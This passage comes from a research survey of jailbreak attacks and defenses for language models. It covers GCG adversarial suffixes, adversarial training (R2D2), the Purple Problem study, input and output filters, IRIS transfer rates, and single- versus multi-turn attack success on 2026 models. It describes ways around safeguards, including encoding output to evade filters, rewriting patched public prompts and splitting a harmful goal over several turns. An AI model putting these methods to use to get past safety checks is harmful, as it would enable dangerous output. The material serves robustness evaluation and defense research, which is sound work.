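The first loss rises with the probability that the model begins with the compliant opening. It is about 2.3 when that probability is 0.9 and about 0.01 when it is 0.01. The second loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the refusal. A third loss, computed on ordinary conversations, helps the model stay useful.

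GCG succeeded on the resulting model, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B. (HarmBench's full tables give slightly different figures for the two Llama models, 32.5% and 30.0%.) The search could not reach a low loss on the trained model, so the suffixes failed at the objective GCG optimizes as well as at producing harmful text. The training seems to have reduced general ability only modestly. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and knowledge, compared with 6.5 for a standard instruction-tuned Mistral 7B.

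A developer can train a small model to be much more resistant to GCG in 16 hours on eight graphics processors, without using a filter. A commercial provider could have done something similar, which would explain why fresh suffixes fail.

R2D2 resisted every attack in the comparison better than Zephyr 7B, a similar model without adversarial training, but the improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train against several different attacks to get protection that generalizes.

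The 5.9% may also make the defense look stronger than it is. R2D2 trains the model to avoid the kind of opening that GCG aims for, and the test also used GCG. An attacker who knew about the training could aim for something else. Part of the improvement over Zephyr must come from the model learning to refuse at all, since Zephyr answered most ordinary harmful requests without a suffix.

### The Purple Problem

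Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, tested defenses against attackers who know about them. A defense can fail because it relies on a poor definition of harmful output or because it doesn't enforce a good one. To test only the second kind of failure, they used an unambiguous definition, under which an output is unsafe if it contains the word "purple".

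Researchers used ChatGPT to write 3,552 questions likely to produce the word "purple" in an answer, such as what color you get by mixing red and blue. They then trained three 7-billion-parameter models to avoid the word, using DPO on pairs of answers with and without it. The models were Vicuna, Llama 2 Chat and an instruction-tuned version of the original Llama. Before the training, the models avoided the word on 11% to 15% of the test questions. Afterwards, all three avoided it on 100%.

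The trained models lost this perfect record when attacked with GCG. When GCG was used to find suffixes that made them begin their answers with "Purple", the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. However, preference optimization had made such suffixes harder to find. On the instruction-tuned Llama, a 20-token suffix found in 100 steps was enough before the training, but afterwards the attack needed a suffix of at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps to find it.

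Kim and colleagues then trained the models further with ten of the successful suffixes, adding one at random to half the training questions. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which each resulting model avoided the word.

| Model | No suffix | New suffixes from the model before this training | Suffixes optimized on the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% |
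| Vicuna | 99.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 100.0% | 100.0% | 7.7% |

The suffixes in the third column were not among the ten used in training, but they came from the same kind of search on the same earlier model. All of them failed on the final model. Training on a few known suffixes can therefore protect a model against new ones, so a provider may still have trained its commercial model on old suffixes even if new ones fail on it.

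The experiment is also a small transfer test. The source and target models differed only by one extra round of training, yet suffixes made for the source never worked on the target. Suffixes made for the target still broke it easily. A model can therefore be almost completely vulnerable to direct attack even when no suffixes transfer to it from a nearly identical model.

The direct attack on the instruction-tuned Llama needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps, 15 times the length and 23 times the steps that the original model required. An evaluation with the usual 20 tokens and 500 steps would probably have made the model look secure. Meade and colleagues ran longer searches than the 2023 study but also used 20-token suffixes, so their low rates on Llama 2 and Gemma may reflect the limits of their search as well as the strength of the models.

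Llama 2 Chat was again the hardest model to attack. Kim and colleagues were surprised that GCG had little success against it when they used the prompt format from its training. They jailbroke the model only after removing that format during the search.

These results may not carry over fully to harmful requests. Making a model say one word is much easier than making it write several paragraphs of usable instructions, and a company can train on far more than ten suffixes. But the word is also far easier to define than harm, and the team did not require the defended models to stay useful, both of which should have made defense easier.

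Kim and colleagues draw a general rule about testing from this. If $D(A)$ is the share of inputs from attack $A$ that a defense withstands, then

$$\text{strength of the defense} = \min_A D(A) \;\le\; D(\text{GCG}).$$

A defense's high score against one attack is only an upper limit on its strength. That limit stays the same however many other attacks fail, and it drops if a better attack succeeds more often. The low success rates of transferred suffixes on newer models therefore give only an upper limit on how robust those models are.

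### Filters before and after the model

An input filter could stop suffixes without any change to the model, because nonsense is easy to recognize. One common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

A string's perplexity is 20 if a model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if each probability is 1 in 5,000. Ordinary sentences have a perplexity closer to 20, and strings from GCG have one closer to 5,000.

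If readable jailbreaks work better than suffixes on a model, that alone is not evidence that the model has a perplexity filter. Such a filter should stop suffixes but let readable prompts through, and PAIR's readable prompts did transfer much better than suffixes to an early 2024 version of GPT-4. But Llama 3 8B, which had no filter, was also far more vulnerable to readable attacks than to GCG.

As far as Mazeika and colleagues knew, Anthropic's interface had a filter when they ran their tests and OpenAI's did not. Filters could therefore explain some of Claude 2's near-total resistance, but probably not GPT-4's. Filters that look for dangerous text are also unlikely to explain the results of the agent tests on GPT-5, because the attacker in those tests wanted ordinary actions such as sending an email.

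Like adversarial training, the input defenses in the Purple Problem worked only against attackers who did not know about them. In one, ChatGPT paraphrased every prompt before the model read it, which should destroy a suffix that depends on exact tokens. This stopped nearly all ordinary GCG suffixes. Once Kim and colleagues took the defenses into account, they broke this one and the two other input defenses they tried.

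Filtering the output did work, because a program that rejects every answer containing "purple" cannot fail, whatever the suffix does to the model. Kim and colleagues found that simple output filters also did very well on existing jailbreak benchmarks, sometimes reducing toxic output by more than 90%. They see this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, whose definitions of harm are simple enough for a filter to enforce.

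Real filters have to detect harm without a perfect definition of it, and classifiers make mistakes even when no one is trying to fool them. An attacker can also get a jailbroken model to write its answer in code to evade the filter. Mazeika and colleagues therefore recommend combining filters with defenses built into the model.

### Stronger suffixes on newer models

If newer models resist suffixes because of their training, they may resist all suffixes or only those that GCG usually finds. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher transfer rates than the studies of ordinary GCG. It also reports that suffixes optimized on one model and one harmful request are already universal and transferable, contrary to the common view that an attacker has to optimize a suffix on several requests and models to make it transfer.

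Their own method, called IRIS, had these success rates on commercial models and one DeepSeek model:

| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% |
| deepseek-reasoner | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 76% |
| o3-mini | 66% |
| o1-mini | 54% |
| o1-preview | 48% |

The 76% on GPT-4o is six times the 12.67% that *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports for GCG on a model of the same name. Differences in the judge, the requests or the number of suffixes tried could explain some of the gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

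If the result is sound, it rules out some explanations for why ordinary GCG suffixes usually failed on GPT-4o. OpenAI cannot have had a filter that stopped optimized suffixes in general, because GPT-4o answered three-quarters of the requests. Any training on older suffixes did not protect it from these new ones. The remaining possibility is that GPT-4o was resistant enough that ordinary GCG suffixes usually failed, but a stronger method could still succeed.

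The rates also do not fall steadily with newer models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering, resisted better than GPT-4o. But o3-mini, the newest of these three reasoning models, had the highest rate among them.

Huang and colleagues also attacked a model protected by Circuit Breaker, a 2024 training method that they describe as the state of the art among defenses. GCG with full access to the model succeeded 2.5% of the time, and IRIS succeeded 25% of the time. The comparison involves no filters or hidden patches, so the tenfold difference must come mainly from the attacks. Similarly, a defense in the Purple Problem looked nearly perfect until someone searched harder. However, three-quarters of the IRIS attempts failed, so the training does seem to have made the model harder to break.

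The IRIS results are from April 2025 or earlier and do not cover GPT-5 or its successors. The low transfer rates on GPT-5 come from GCG strings made on one small model, so GPT-5 and its successors could also be vulnerable to a stronger search. An adaptive attack has already done far better than plain GCG on Claude Sonnet 4.

### Combinations of readable techniques in 2026

A model that resists suffixes can still be vulnerable to readable jailbreaks. A suffix leaves the harmful request in plain view and is meant to make the model comply anyway. A readable jailbreak can disguise the request, for example as a missing chapter in a technical manual, so that the model may not recognize what it is being asked to do. Training the model to refuse requests it recognizes as harmful will not help much in that case.

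Timm and colleagues tested readable and encoded jailbreaks on the leading models of July 2026. They collected 67 techniques, such as role-play, false authority and text encodings, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The requests covered five areas of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The team called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

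| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The success of readable attacks therefore depended on the target model as heavily as it does for suffixes. Every model was tested with the same 500 expert attacks, which had not been tuned to any of the models. More than three-quarters of the attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, and none were on Claude Fable 5. Someone who tested only Grok and Gemini would have concluded that jailbreaks transfer easily between 2026 models.

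Patching does not protect the weaker models against public techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, notes that the building blocks of some successful attacks came from forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes. Providers may well have blocked the original prompts, but rewritten versions still worked.

Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger models' results to layers of defenses that the companies had been improving for more than a year. Anthropic introduced separate classifiers to screen for dangerous content with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent that July. The tests ran through the companies' interfaces, so they measured each model and its filters together. They also covered the areas where developers have worked hardest on safeguards.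 The same models might do worse on fraud or harassment, where companies may use looser filters.

A count of zero is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 0.3%. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so if the sample was representative, up to 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues express this uncertainty as a cost, estimating that an attacker using their tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists. The corresponding costs were $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

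The scoring was also strict, so an attack that worked on 70% of requests would not count as universal, although it would be very useful to an attacker. Compared with human labels, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured rate of 75%. The judges probably missed fewer successes for the strongest attacks, since hundreds of attacks passed on Grok, but some powerful attacks may have scored just below 75%.

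None of the 1,500 attacks was an optimized suffix. Timm and colleagues left out GCG and every other method that searches repeatedly against a target, because running them for so many requests would have cost too much. They note that these methods can be especially effective on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zero success rates for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't directly measure resistance to suffixes, just as a low success rate for suffixes would be weak evidence of resistance to role-play.

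### Attacks over several turns

A suffix attack usually consists of a single message, but a real attacker can reply to a refusal. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared the two situations for 15 commercial models. They work at Cisco, a network equipment and security company. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the 15 models together faced 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could rephrase the request, take on a role or escalate step by step. These are the success rates for seven of the models:

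| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are almost equal in the first column, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often when the attacker could continue the conversation. Testing only single messages would have missed this difference. An attacker can spread a harmful goal over several turns so that no single message looks dangerous, and a model trained to reject dangerous messages may then not reject any of them.

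All three Amazon Nova models in the study resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts. The two tests used different sets of prompts, and the team chose many of the single prompts because they were known to work well, so the results do not isolate the effect of adding turns. They do show that a model's rank in one test is a poor guide to its rank in the other.

GPT-5.4 failed two percentage points less often than GPT-5.2 on single-message attacks, but about one point more often on attacks over several turns. The one-point difference could easily be chance, since there were fewer than 500 multi-turn attacks per model on average. Still, there is no sign that the improvement on single messages carried over to conversations.

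Conley and Chang say they tested the base models, without the system messages and content filters that a finished product might add. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says that such guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". A product built on GPT-5.4 could therefore be safer than 24.68% suggests. But outsiders can reach these models only through the providers' interfaces, so they cannot be certain that no filter was active during the tests.

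Reasoning also appears to make models more resistant, separately from patches, filters and differences in safety training. In the two rows for Grok 4.1 Fast, turning on the model's reasoning mode cut the multi-turn success rate by almost 45 points in an otherwise identical test. Timm and colleagues likewise write that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, since it has more room to detect a manipulative prompt. The commercial models of 2023 had no such mode. Researchers therefore need to know whether reasoning was on before they credit a suffix's failure on a newer model to better safety training.
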